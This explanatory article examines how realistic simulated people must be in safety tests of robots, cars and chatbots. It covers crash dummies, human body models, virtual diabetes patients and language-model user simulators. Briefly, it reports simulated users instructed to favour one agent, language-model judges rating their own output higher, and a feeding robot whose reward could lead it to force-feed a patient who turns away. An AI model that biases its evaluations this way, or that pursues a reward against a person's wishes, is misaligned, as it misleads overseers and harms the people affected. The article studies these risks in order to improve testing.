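# How faithful simulated people must be for safety tests of robots and chatbots

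## What a simulated person stands in for

A simulated person is anything that takes a real person's place in a safety test. Crash test dummies are a familiar example. Others exist only as software, such as a computer model of a skeleton with its organs, an animated patient sitting in front of a robot arm, or a language model that types the customer's half of a conversation. The robot, vehicle or chatbot is the agent under test, and the test checks whether it would harm real people.

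Engineers use simulated people mostly because testing on real ones is dangerous. Before crash-test dummies existed, carmakers ran tests with cadavers, animals and volunteers. Lawrence Patrick, a biomechanics professor at Wayne State University in Detroit, rode a rocket sled more than 400 times to collect data on how a body behaves in a crash. Robots that touch people pose a milder version of the same problem. In *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, San, Ravichandram and colleagues (2025) built a simulated head because testing different ways of putting a spoon into a real mouth raises ethical and safety concerns. The people who most need such a robot can also be the hardest to recruit. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021) could not include anyone with a motor impairment, citing COVID-19 and safety, and instead tested its feeding robot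 on people who had experience of feeding others.

Training robots with real people would also be slow. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) trained robots to feed, wash and scratch simulated patients. Each control policy (the learned rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement) took 50,000 practice trials of 20 seconds. With a real patient, that would be about 278 hours of continuous care for each of the eight policies they trained.

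Regulators have a further reason to use simulated people, because legal tests must give repeatable results. Rhule, writing on the American rules for crash dummies, says compliance tests had to meet this requirement after a court case involving Chrysler. They also had to use demonstrably accurate tools and base the verdict on instrument readings rather than opinion. A volunteer's report that the seat belt felt fine would not meet that last requirement.

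### The main kinds

A crash dummy has roughly the size, weight and joints of a human body, and contains instruments that record forces, bending and acceleration. Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal crashes, dates from 1976 and at first came only in the size of the average North American man. Newer designs carry far more instruments. The THOR-05F, a small female dummy, has over 150 sensors, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025). Because dummies don't bruise or bleed, researchers need an injury risk function, a curve that turns a measured load into a probability of injury, to estimate what would happen to a person.

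A human body model (HBM) represents a person in a computer simulation of a crash. It divides bone, organ and soft tissue into many small elements and calculates how each one deforms, so it can estimate the strain inside a brain or a rib. Simpler simulations treat the body as rigid segments linked by joints and give only motion and forces, according to *Assessment of Pedestrians’ Head and Lower Limb Injuries in Tram–Pedestrian Collisions*. One widely used HBM is THUMS, a Toyota model of an average-sized man. Consumer ratings use HBMs too. Euro NCAP's *Human Body Model Simulations in Frontal Impacts* (2026) covers which crashes carmakers simulate, how they seat the model in the car and how they qualify it for use.

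Movement models of pedestrians and patients represent what a person does and usually omit tissue. The sophisticated ones are musculoskeletal simulations, in which virtual muscles pull on virtual bones. Most of these replay recorded human movement. *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations* explains that predicting the effect of a surgery or an assistive device requires a model that can generate movement nobody has recorded. The patients in Erickson and colleagues' simulator are crude jointed figures that take a pose and hold it. The scripted pedestrian in a car test is cruder still, a mannequin with legs that swing from the hip, mounted on a motorised platform.

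The newest kind is the user simulator, a language model prompted or trained to play the human side of a conversation. It writes the user's turns and often rates the agent afterwards, two jobs that Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. In a customer-service test, for example, the simulator receives a written goal, such as changing a flight within a budget, talks to the agent until the matter is settled, and may then fill in a satisfaction survey. Developers use the same setup to test agents for software engineering and clinical diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues observe that developers often assume, without checking, that simulated users are faithful to real ones.

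### From the agent's action to harm

Robots and chatbots rarely harm a person in one step. The agent's action reaches the person as physical contact or a message, which has a physical or mental effect. The person responds, and the agent acts again based on that response. After some number of rounds, somebody may count the outcome as harm.

A simulated person can go wrong at several points along this chain. Compliance here means how far tissue and joints give way under force, not how cooperative the person is. It largely determines how hard a contact is. The body's size, shape and strength determine where the contact lands and what injury a given load does. Reactions are whatever the person does next. Preferences are what the person wants and what they would count as harm. They determine how to judge the outcome, but they also affect what happens before it, because someone who does not want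 the soup turns away from it. With a chatbot, the test depends almost entirely on reactions and preferences, and body and compliance matter only if the conversation leads someone to do something physical.

A woman who cannot lift her arms and eats with a robot's help might turn her head when the spoon is five centimetres from her mouth.

The spoon now meets the corner of her mouth, or her cheek. How hard it presses depends on how much her skin, lips and neck yield. San and colleagues modelled this contact force using a soft head around a rigid skull and a jaw that opens and closes. They varied the angle and depth of the spoon and found that going straight in and straight out kept forces low, with a peak of 2.89 newtons on the way in. But they held the head still, reasoning that many patients have limited head movement, and they had not yet compared the simulated forces with measurements from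 real mouths. The model also lacks a working tongue and lips. The 2.89 newtons may be a fair estimate for a patient who keeps still, but not for the woman who has just turned.

A simulated person also stands in for the robot's effect on the person being fed. San and colleagues equate comfort with low contact force, but *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* rejected force as a measure of comfort in its own study because every bite jolts the fork, often by noticeably more than the small contacts that might make the transfer unpleasant. In San and colleagues' best case, the force peaks just as the jaw closes on the spoon, so their measurement may partly reflect the bite itself. Relating force to discomfort requires data from people, which a more detailed simulated head would not supply.

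A person being fed by a robot might pull back, clench her teeth on the spoon or tell the robot to stop. Erickson and colleagues' simulated patients did none of this, because the software set each one's head at a random angle at the start of a trial and kept it there. The researchers argued that this should not matter: their policies receive the head's position and angle ten times a second and keep no memory of earlier readings, so a policy processes a moving head as a series of still ones. For feeding, the argument held up fairly well. When eight volunteers put on virtual reality headsets and took the patient's place, one robot's success rate went from 77% with simulated patients to 100%, and the other's from 75% to 63%. But the argument covers only situations that came up in training, and the simulated patients never turned their heads with the spoon between their teeth. The volunteers did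 not feel the virtual spoon, so the study also could not show what such a turn does to a real mouth.

The robot's next movement depends on what its training rewarded. Erickson and colleagues rewarded their feeding policies for bringing the spoon closer to the mouth and getting food in, and penalized them for spills and large forces. If a patient turns her head away, a policy like that will probably move the spoon to follow her mouth. This is clumsy if she turned to answer a friend, but if she turned because she had eaten enough, the robot is force-feeding her and still earning reward because it does so gently. Real people sometimes decline a bite, but a test with a simulated patient who never does cannot reveal this fault. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that their policies assume a person who collaborates.

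In the study by Erickson and colleagues, one robot succeeded in 13% of simulated bed-bathing trials and the other in 28%, but neither succeeded with real people. One robot's arm moved away from the person it was supposed to wash. The failures came from how the simulated man and woman were modeled, each with a single fixed torso height and no bend at the waist. After the researchers varied torso height and waist bend and retrained the robots, average success with real people across the four tasks rose from 16% to 37% for one robot and from 50% to 55% for the other. One robot got worse at feeding, dropping from 63% to 45%, though eight people are too few to make much of that. The old and new policies scored about the same with simulated patients, so the simulated results alone gave no reason to prefer the new ones, even though they did better on average with real people.

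### Fidelity, validity and two kinds of checking

Fidelity is how closely a simulated person matches real people on some stated property, such as torso height, skin stiffness or the way a body reflects radar. For the mechanical response of dummies and body models, the usual word is biofidelity. Validity is a property of a conclusion drawn from a test, which is valid if the evidence supports it. Erickson and colleagues' original simulated patients had some fidelity, because their heights, weights and joint limits came from published averages. The conclusion that the robots could bathe people was still wrong, because it depended on how people vary, and the averages left that out.

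A single study can also use different simulated people for different conclusions. *Can construction helmets save lives?* reconstructed a head injury at work, using THUMS to work out how the victim's head moved. Because the brain in THUMS is coarse, the researchers then applied that motion to a separate model with much smaller elements to study strain in the brain tissue.

Checking a model also involves both verification and validation. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (Pathmanathan, 2024), defines verification as checking whether the programmers implemented the model correctly and how large the numerical error is. Validation is checking whether the model represents the real world accurately. *Material Models and Properties in the Finite Element Analysis of Knee Ligaments*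 repeats the engineers' summary that verification is solving the equations right and validation is solving the right equations. For the simulated head, verification might mean dividing the soft tissue more finely and confirming that the forces barely change. Validation would mean pressing an instrumented spoon against real cheeks. A model can pass verification and still fail validation, but verification is worth doing first because an unverified model may agree with the data only because two errors cancel.

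Validation, too, is always for some purpose. *Reliability and Minimal Detectable Change Values for Predictions of Knee Forces* defines it as accuracy from the perspective of the model's intended uses, and Hicks, Uchida and colleagues (2015), in *Is My Model Good Enough?*, accordingly begin their guidelines for movement models with the research question. Suitable comparison data can also be hard to find. Crash researchers rely heavily on cadavers, whose muscles do not tense. *Neck Motion and Injuries of Small Females and Midsize Males* therefore describes comparing one body model with cadavers while the model's muscles are switched off, and with living volunteers while they are switched on. But researchers cannot ethically put volunteers through a crash violent enough to injure them, so the comparison data for a tensed neck in a severe crash also come from stand-ins.

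### Why looking real is not enough

Two American pedestrian safety tests show that a simulated person's appearance has little to do with predicting injury. Testers check whether a car brakes for someone in the road by using a mannequin that must look like a pedestrian to the car's cameras and radar. In *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe shrouds at the feet that make the mannequin appear to touch the ground. They also measured the radar reflections of an adult and a child mannequin over several days. The reflections varied moderately between sessions, and the adult's varied most when it faced directly towards or away from the sensor.

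That work doesn't show how badly the hood would injure a pedestrian's head. To measure that, testers strike the car with separate head and leg forms, which look little like a pedestrian. In September 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* that 102 vehicle models had met its new criteria for injury to the head, hips, knees and legs. A car could pass the head-form tests and still fail to brake for the mannequin, or the reverse.

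Evidence is better when it links the simulated person to what happened to real people. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) picked two car seats, from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, that had protected women's and men's necks differently in actual crashes. He tested both seats at 16 km/h with average female and male dummies. The dummies' responses differed noticeably, so making the male dummy more like a real man would not have made it an adequate stand-in for a woman. Svensson concludes that results from one sex's dummy are inadequate for understanding the other's response.

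Fluency can make a user simulator seem more faithful than it is, just as a lifelike face can for a physical stand-in. A transcript can read exactly like a real customer's even when the simulated customer is far more patient than most people. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable language models do not reliably simulate users more faithfully.

Pathmanathan gives "Is the device safe?" as an example of a question too broad for a model to answer. "Is this simulated person realistic?" is too broad in the same way, because the realism needed depends on the conclusion being drawn. A tester first needs to settle the specific question or decision, and then the context of use, which is the model's role in answering that question and how much is left to other evidence. Erickson and colleagues' patients give some support to the claim that a spoon will reach the mouth of a cooperative person. San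 and colleagues' head might one day support a claim about how hard the spoon presses on someone who keeps still, once they have checked its forces against real mouths. Neither can show that the robot will stop when the person turns away.

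## Deciding how much fidelity a conclusion needs

Concluding that a spoon can bruise a patient's gum requires much less fidelity than concluding that it bruises fewer than one patient in a thousand, even when both conclusions come from the same test. Most conclusions about harm are one of five kinds: a failure can occur, agent A is safer than agent B, the harm rate is about x, the harm rate is below x, or one of these holds for a specified population, such as adults who have had a stroke.

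### What each kind of claim needs

To show that a failure can occur, a tester needs one failure and a good reason to think a real person could trigger it. It doesn't matter how often simulated people behave that way. If a simulated patient turns her head at every second bite and a feeding robot's spoon hits her cheek, the tester has found a real fault, because real patients also turn their heads, though less often. The claim doesn't hold if the failure depends on something no person could do, such as twisting the neck all the way round.

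A comparison between two agents can be correct despite large simulation errors, as long as the errors affect both agents about equally. Simulated customers who are too patient will inflate both chatbots' scores, but the better one may still score higher. The comparison can go wrong when the errors differ between agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, told simulated users to favor one agent by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three existing sets of fidelity measures they tried detected the bias. Their own measure, which compares the simulated ranking with one from real users, did detect it, though agreement fell by only 0.04. A simulator could have this bias without being instructed to, since earlier studies found that language models acting as judges rate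 their own output more highly.

Estimating how often a harm occurs requires simulated people who do the relevant things about as often as real people do, which is much harder to achieve. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent with different language models playing the user, and the agent's measured success rate changed with the choice of model. The average gap between success rates with simulated users and with real users in the United States (the calibration error) was about 15 percentage points. An estimate that far off might still be of some use for a chatbot that fails a third of its tasks, but not for a harm that happens once in a hundred conversations.

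If the claim is only that the harm rate is below x, the simulation can err toward overstating harm. A robot that passes a test on a simulated cheek that bruises more easily than a real one has passed a harder test. But it can be difficult to tell which errors make a test harder. A simulated customer who complains about every mistake also tells the chatbot where it went wrong, which can make the test easier than it looks. A real customer who says nothing and leaves with the wrong ticket may be worse off.

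Claims about a specific population need simulated people who vary as that population does. The University of Padova's simulator of type 2 diabetes drew on data from 204 healthy people and 51 patients with early-stage disease. According to *Tailoring the Padova Type 2 Diabetes Simulator for Treatment Guidance*, it describes early-stage patients reliably but is unsuitable for testing treatments in people with advanced disease, or in other age or ethnic groups. The experiments that would provide the missing data are expensive and hard on the patients.

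### How small errors add up

For any claim about a rate, the tester needs to know how far off the rate could be if the simulated person is slightly wrong at every turn. The simulation lemma addresses this. It is a standard result in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns from rewards for its actions. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to Kearns and Singh (2002). A version for safety tests takes a few steps to derive.

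At any moment in a test, given everything that has happened so far, a real person might respond in several ways, each with some probability, and the simulated person has its own probabilities. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of responses. It is 0 if the probabilities match exactly and 1 if the two have no possible response in common. If real patients turn away from the spoon 3% of the time at that moment, simulated ones turn away 2% of the time, and both otherwise hold still, the distance is 0.01. The response must include everything the person contributes to the outcome, even how far her cheek gives way.

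Now imagine 21 versions of a 20-turn test with the same agent. In version 0 the simulated person gives all 20 responses. In version 1 a real person gives the first response and the simulated person gives the rest, and so on up to version 20, where the real person gives them all. Two neighboring versions differ only in who responds at a single turn. The probability of harm can therefore differ between them by at most the total variation distance at that turn, averaged over the histories that real people would have produced up to then. Getting from version 0 to version 20 takes 20 of these steps, so for a test with T turns:

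|P_real(harm) − P_sim(harm)| ≤ E[d₁] + E[d₂] + … + E[d_T]

Here dₜ is the distance at turn t and E is the average over histories. With 20 turns and a distance of 0.01 at each, the harm rate could be off by up to 0.2. If one simulated test in 1,000 ended in harm, the real rate could be anything from 0 to 0.201, a range too wide to tell whether it is near 0.001. To limit the possible error to 0.001, the distance would have to average 0.00005 per turn, or one response in 20,000. Even checking for such a close match would take a very large number of human responses.

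Adding up the distances overstates the error, because a simulated conversation can diverge from the real one only once. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two still overlap. If the distance is at most 0.01 after every possible history, each turn preserves at least 99% of the overlap, so at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, remains after 20 turns. The maximum error is then 0.18 instead of 0.2. For a 200-turn test, adding the distances gives 2, which is impossible for a probability, while the overlap method gives 0.87.

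Lobel and Parr also prove that nobody can improve on their bound without further assumptions. Their example can be recast as a safety test in which the simulated person always stays safe, but the real one has a 1% chance at each turn of doing something that irreversibly leads to harm. After 20 turns, 18% of real people have come to harm and no simulated ones have. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better mathematics won't close this gap, so developers have to change what they train the simulator to match.

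### Why errors on the way to harm matter most

The bound counts every mismatch as if it did the greatest possible damage, but most do much less. The exact difference in harm rates can be calculated turn by turn. Each possible response contributes the gap between its real and simulated probabilities, multiplied by the chance that harm follows if the simulated person takes over from there. These contributions are added up over all responses, averaged over histories, and summed over turns. Shifting probability between two responses that are equally likely to end in harm adds nothing to the total.

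Suppose simulated customers write "Yes, please" where real ones write "yeah ok". The distance at that turn could be close to 1, but if the chatbot treats both answers the same way, the harm rate doesn't change. Now suppose one real patient in 1,000 clamps her teeth on the robot's spoon, jerks away and hurts herself, and simulated patients never do this. The distances add up to only 0.001, but the simulation misses all of the harm.

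An average fidelity score can hide the loss of behavior that a safety test depends on. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues cut some simulated conversations short, which gave the simulated users less chance to inspect the agent's work, find faults and ask for corrections. Yet some of the scores for resemblance to real users went up. The simulated users had been writing more turns than real users, so the cut brought the conversations closer to a realistic length.

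Developers can look for the errors that matter by varying the simulated people's behavior and measuring how the harm rate changes. In *Risk of hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes management*, Roversi, Camerlingo and colleagues (2024) did this with simulated diabetes patients who misjudge the carbohydrates in a meal or take insulin at the wrong time, and ranked such behaviors by their effect on the risk of low blood sugar. Such a ranking can help a developer decide which human data to pay for, but it depends on the simulator and will miss any route to harm that the simulator leaves out.

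The bound also applies to only one agent at a time, because it averages over the situations that agent leads people into, and a different agent may lead them into others. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, illustrate the problem with a shop that always orders the same stock and always sells out. The shop's sales data can't show whether a larger order would also have sold, so updating the retailer's simulator with those data doesn't help. Similarly, a developer who has watched patients eat from a slow robot has learned little about how they react to a fast one.

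Simulation error weakens comparisons between agents. If each agent's simulated harm rate could be off by up to 0.2, only a difference of more than 0.4 guarantees that the safer-looking agent is safer. Errors that the two agents share will often cancel, so a smaller difference can still be informative if the tester has some evidence that the errors are shared.

### What a test without failures shows

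Suppose an agent completes n independent simulated tests without harming anyone. If its harm rate with simulated people were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 3,000 tests without harm put the harm rate with simulated people below 0.001 with 95% confidence.

That is the harm rate with simulated people. In the 20-turn example, the rate with real people could still be as high as 0.201. A million tests without harm would shrink the simulated part to 0.000003 but leave the other 0.2 unchanged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 language-model user simulators with 451 people on the same tasks and concluded that success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator. Beyond a certain point, extra simulated tests waste computing time, and the money would be better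 spent on finding out how real people differ from simulated ones.

The tests also have to be independent. Running each of 300 virtual patients ten times gives 3,000 tests but only 300 different patients. When a language model plays the same customer in slightly different words, the number of tests overstates their variety even more.

With real people, the rule applies directly to the real harm rate, at least for the kind of people in the trial, but testers must recruit 3,000 of them and expose them to the risk. Statistical methods that combine a few human trials with many simulated ones can reduce that number.

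### How regulators match evidence to risk

Deciding how much error is acceptable takes more than this arithmetic, and engineers who simulate medical devices have a procedure for it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the procedure in 2018 as the verification and validation standard V&V 40, and the FDA extended it in guidance issued in November 2023.

Pathmanathan explains that once a manufacturer has settled the question and the context of use, it assesses the model risk, which is the possibility that relying on the model leads to a wrong decision that hurts someone. This risk has two parts. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with laboratory, animal or clinical evidence. Decision consequence is how badly a wrong answer could hurt the patient and how likely that harm is, regardless of how good the model is.

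When a team uses a simulated head to help choose which spoon angles to try on supervised volunteers, the head has little influence, and a wrong choice might mean an uncomfortable bite. If the company relies on the same head alone to justify selling the robot for unsupervised home use, its influence is as high as it can be, and a wrong decision could mean choking. The second use therefore needs far better evidence.

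The manufacturer then plans that evidence. The FDA's guidance lists eight categories, including comparisons with laboratory experiments and with animals or patients. For virtual patients, developers can also compare the whole simulated group with data from a real population, without matching each virtual patient to a real one. Within each category, the manufacturer chooses a level of rigor to suit the risk. For example, a laboratory comparison might use one sample, several, or enough for statistical analysis. Before collecting the evidence, the manufacturer explains in writing why it should be enough, and the FDA recommends discussing the plan with its staff at that point. Afterwards, the manufacturer judges again whether the results support the intended use.

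In the discussion after Pathmanathan's talk, his colleague Brent Craven said that even V&V 40 doesn't quantify credibility, and that the decision often comes down to a somewhat subjective justification. Without a required score, people can use the procedure for everything from heart valves to hip implants, but they can also make a well-written case for a poor model. Worked examples help a little, such as ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), which applies the standard to part of a knee implant, using a model to identify the worst-case size for fatigue testing.

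Finn Donaldson, another of Pathmanathan's colleagues, said a manufacturer could in theory get a high-risk device approved on simulation alone, but called it "a hard road to travel". He expected a mixture of simulated and clinical data to be easier.

The 2023 guidance covers models that rest on physical laws or known mechanisms and excludes machine learning, so it doesn't cover a language model playing a patient. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, an FDA draft, describes a similar procedure for judging whether AI models that support decisions about drugs are adequate for their context of use. Influence and consequence apply equally well to a chatbot test, because neither depends on how the model works inside. The evidence for a simulated patient should probably be stronger, though. Physical laws give an engineer some reason to trust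 a model of bone slightly outside the conditions of the experiment, but nothing comparable supports a language model's prediction of how a frightened patient would reply.

### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

Regulators have rarely let simulated people replace a whole stage of testing, but one has done so with simulated diabetes patients. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An artificial pancreas measures their blood sugar with a sensor, and a control algorithm calculates how much insulin a pump should deliver. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar (hypoglycemia), which can be dangerous.

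The universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator of how the body handles glucose and insulin after a meal. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including artificial-pancreas algorithms (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014, *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*). This let developers skip the animal experiments, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The simulator had 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children, and could simulate 24 hours of treatment in under two seconds.

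Algorithms still had to be tested in people after simulation. Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers, describes simulation as replacing the animal stage, with clinical trials still to follow. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* calls supervised tests in a controlled setting essential before patients use a system at home, where conditions are more demanding. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee the same in people, and says simulation serves to test extreme situations and rule out bad designs. In V&V 40's terms, the simulator had a lot of influence over whether an algorithm could enter a supervised trial and much less over whether patients could use it at home.

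The virtual patients were based on less evidence than a reader might expect from how many there were. Each one is a set of values for the model's parameters, such as how strongly the body responds to insulin. At the time of the first release, the developers had reliable distributions of these values only for adults without diabetes. Dalla Man and colleagues report that the developers kept the variation between those adults and shifted some of the averages to represent diabetes. The developers then made the virtual children more sensitive to insulin and the virtual adolescents less sensitive. A claim about diabetic children therefore relied largely on data from healthy adults.

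The FDA accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor for a single meal only. Dalla Man and colleagues caution that simulating several meals in a row would give unrealistic results, because a virtual patient's parameters stay fixed, unlike a real patient's. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, later added variation within the day and extended the simulator's range to a single day. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, the simulator also doesn't model physical activity, so it can't support a conclusion about someone who goes running after lunch.

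The 2008 version also underestimated hypoglycemia, as Resalat and colleagues (2019) report in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. Insulin works more strongly when glucose falls below a certain level, and the original equations left this out. An algorithm that gave too much insulin could therefore look safer in the simulator than it was, and testers could wrongly conclude that its harm rate was below some limit. Supervised human trials gave doctors a chance to catch such an algorithm before anyone used it at home.

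To repair the model, Dalla Man and colleagues used data from 32 patients whose blood sugar experimenters had deliberately lowered to 50 milligrams per deciliter. They fitted a simplified version of the model to the readings taken before glucose dropped to 60, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, as the researchers had expected, because this version lacked the body's defense against low blood sugar. This is fairly weak support, since any model that predicted too low would have done as well. They also added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, to the full simulator. Visentin then validated the new version against 96 after-meal glucose traces from 24 patients.

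Validation is more convincing when virtual patients are tested against data that wasn't used to build them. In *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues (2010) used matched groups from a clinical trial of blood-sugar control, 211 patients in all, to check whether predictions from their virtual intensive-care patients were independent of the data used to build them.

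Some uses need less proof than the FDA's did. Schiavon, Visentin and colleagues compared two long-acting insulins in the UVA/Padova simulator to guide the design of a clinical trial. If the simulated results had been better for the wrong insulin, the trial would have been less efficient, but it could have exposed the mistake.

### Testing with unrealistic people

There is a good case for not worrying about realism at all. Software testers have long fed programs random input to see what breaks, even though real users don't type that way. Stress tests of robots and chatbots work on the same principle. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes simulations in which the glucose sensor drops out, the patient eats without telling the system, or the patient badly misjudges the carbohydrates in a meal. Such events are rare and could be dangerous, so researchers can't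 simply arrange for them to happen to real patients. In a simulation, they can learn that an algorithm handles an unannounced meal badly without knowing how often patients forget to announce one.

An unrealistic simulated person can still show that a failure is possible, provided a real person could produce the trigger and a real body would suffer the harm. It can also reveal a fault when the robot or chatbot must respect a limit whatever the person does. If a robot arm must never push with more than a set force, a simulated patient with an anatomically impossible neck can expose a real fault, because the limit applies to the arm. Similarly, a chatbot that reveals another customer's address in reply to gibberish has a fault even if no customer ever types that gibberish.

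A more ambitious version of the argument is that stress tests could even show that an agent is safe. If simulated people did everything real people might do, and the agent harmed none of them, it wouldn't matter how often each behavior occurs in life. A tester can come close to covering the full range of a few physical quantities, such as torso height and head angle, but not the full range of conversations. Even with only ten possible replies per turn, a 20-turn conversation can go 10²⁰ ways.

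A simulator's makers may also remove the people a stress test should look for. The 2013 version of the UVA/Padova simulator discards virtual patients with physiologically implausible values, which is sensible because a developer may learn nothing about real patients from a failure on an impossible one. But it also discards patients whose combination of values is furthest from the average, beyond the 95th percentile. This makes the remaining group more typical and may exclude rare but real patients whom an algorithm is most likely to hurt.

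Fixing every failure that turns up with strange simulated people can also make a robot worse at its job. A feeding robot that learns to stop at the slightest twitch will do well in a stress test full of sudden movements but may leave a patient with a tremor hungry. Developers need to try the repaired robot on ordinary patients before they count the change as an improvement. The number of failures in a stress test also doesn't measure safety. A robot that fails ten times may still hurt more people in use than one that fails thirty times, because the testers decided how often each kind of trouble came up in the test.

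## Bodies: predicting injury from a model of anatomy

Estimating how likely a particular blow is to break a rib requires a simulated body that deforms realistically and data linking the loads on it to injuries in real people. A stress test can't provide that estimate. Car-safety researchers have worked on predicting injuries this way for decades, and their work on rib fractures shows how much progress they have made.

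### Dummies and body models

Crash-test dummies must be reusable, which more or less rules out bones that break. Pipkorn, Jakobsson and colleagues (2023) add in *The SAFER HBM* that metal and rubber imitate living tissue poorly. Engineers therefore estimate chest injury from coarse measurements, such as how far the belt pushes the chest in. Each dummy also suits one direction of impact, frontal for Hybrid III and THOR and side for WorldSID. A human body model (HBM) can simulate impacts from any direction and measure rib strain, which is how much each rib stretches relative to its length.

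If the WorldSID dummy's arm lines up with its top rib, the arm pushes the rib in. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, report that a small change in arm position can raise the rib's deflection from about 20 to 40 millimetres, which moves the estimated risk of chest injury from 0% to 50%. Carmakers responded by finding ways to lift the arm clear of the rib, and the problem has influenced the design of their side airbags. This effect may have little to do with real people, since the dummy's ribs are wider than human ribs at that level and its arm may be too stiff. Euro NCAP now allows a different assessment of that rib under certain conditions, one of which is that the carmaker shows with an HBM that arm position doesn't increase the load on a human chest.

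The WorldSID side-impact dummy scores 7.6 overall on an international biofidelity scale, which counts as good, while earlier side-impact dummies scored between 2.3 and 4.7. But the overall score doesn't reflect the dummy's poor component rating for how its neck twists. This matters because Euro NCAP is considering using WorldSID to assess brain injury in side impacts, where the brain-injury measure often depends mainly on that twisting.

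A more humanlike dummy doesn't automatically give a better estimate of injury. When Euro NCAP adopted the THOR dummy for frontal tests, it had no reliable injury risk function for THOR's chest, so it set the chest limits largely by comparing the stiffness of THOR's ribcage with Hybrid III's.

### Validating a body model in steps

SAFER HBM is a Swedish model of an average man, developed since 2008 from a version of THUMS. *Building Trust in HBM Injury Risk Predictions* (Larsson and Mishra, 2025) describes how its developers check the ribs, from the smallest part upwards. They first check that simulated bone carries the same stress as real bone at a given strain. Then they bend single ribs from front to back and compare force and strain with experiments. Next they press an impactor into the whole ribcage. They then put the complete body through a 40 km/h frontal sled test and compare its motion,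 belt forces and rib strains with experiments. They compare predicted fractures with real ones only after all these steps.

Testing the whole body without first testing its parts would be quicker but much less informative. A model with ribs that are too stiff and cartilage that is too soft might still have a chest that deforms by the right amount, but the strain in the ribs would be wrong, and so would any fracture risk calculated from it.

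Checking each region separately also shows which conclusions a model can support. *Hello, world! VIVA+* introduces models of an average woman and an average man, with detailed bones and simplified organs. In frontal and side impacts to the chest, the models responded much as human bodies had in experiments. But the simplified organs made the abdomen too stiff once a bar pushed in more than 40 millimetres, and the shoulder was slightly too stiff. A tester could reasonably use these models to study the ribs but should hesitate to use them for a deep blow to the abdomen.

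### What cadavers, volunteers and real crashes supply

Cadavers are the main source of data at loads high enough to cause injury. Researchers know the speed, belt position and force, and can count the broken ribs afterwards. In one series that Pipkorn and colleagues used in 2023, experimenters swung a 23.4-kilogram pendulum into the chests of ten cadavers, five at each of two speeds. But cadavers lack muscle tone and vary greatly. Larsson and Mishra mention one sled test set-up that broke from 2 to 14 ribs in different male cadavers.

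Fractures can also complicate comparisons between a model and a cadaver. *Effect of occupant and restraint variability in reclined positions on submarining probability* relies for validation on 50 km/h tests of reclined cadavers, all of which sustained pelvis and rib fractures. SAFER HBM predicts the risk of fracture but doesn't simulate the break, so its pelvis stays whole. After a cadaver's pelvis breaks, the cadaver and the model may move differently, which makes any later mismatch hard to interpret.

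Volunteers' muscles tense during tests, but the loads are low, so the data are suitable only for modeling the seconds before a crash. For example, SAFER HBM's developers validated its muscle control for braking and lane changes.

Real crashes subject living people to loads high enough to injure them, but reconstructions of these crashes rely on uncertain inputs, because nobody recorded exactly how the driver was sitting or where the belt lay. Larsson and Mishra describe seven reconstructions that used recorded crash decelerations and models of production seats, belts and airbags inside a generic car body. Two of the seven occupants had broken ribs. SAFER HBM predicted generally high risks, with the highest in those two cases. This is encouraging, but with seven crashes it could easily be luck.

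### Scoring a response against human data

To decide whether a model responds like a human body, researchers need to compare its response curve with several human curves that differ. Euro NCAP's *Qualification Procedure for Human Body Models* (2026), known as CP 550, gives a standard method for this comparison.

In a chest test, for example, an impactor presses into several cadavers' chests, and researchers plot force against compression for each cadaver. Software matches points that lie equally far along each curve, then averages them. Around each point on the average curve, it draws an ellipse showing how much the cadavers varied in force and compression. Together, the ellipses form a corridor.

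The ellipse score compares the simulated curve with this corridor point by point. A point within one standard deviation of the average scores 1, a point more than two away scores 0, and the score falls linearly in between. A second score, dynamic arc-length warping (DALW), first shifts points along the simulated curve to line it up as well as possible with the average, then applies the same ellipses. A model whose chest gives way in the right pattern but slightly too early can therefore do badly on the ellipse score and well on DALW.

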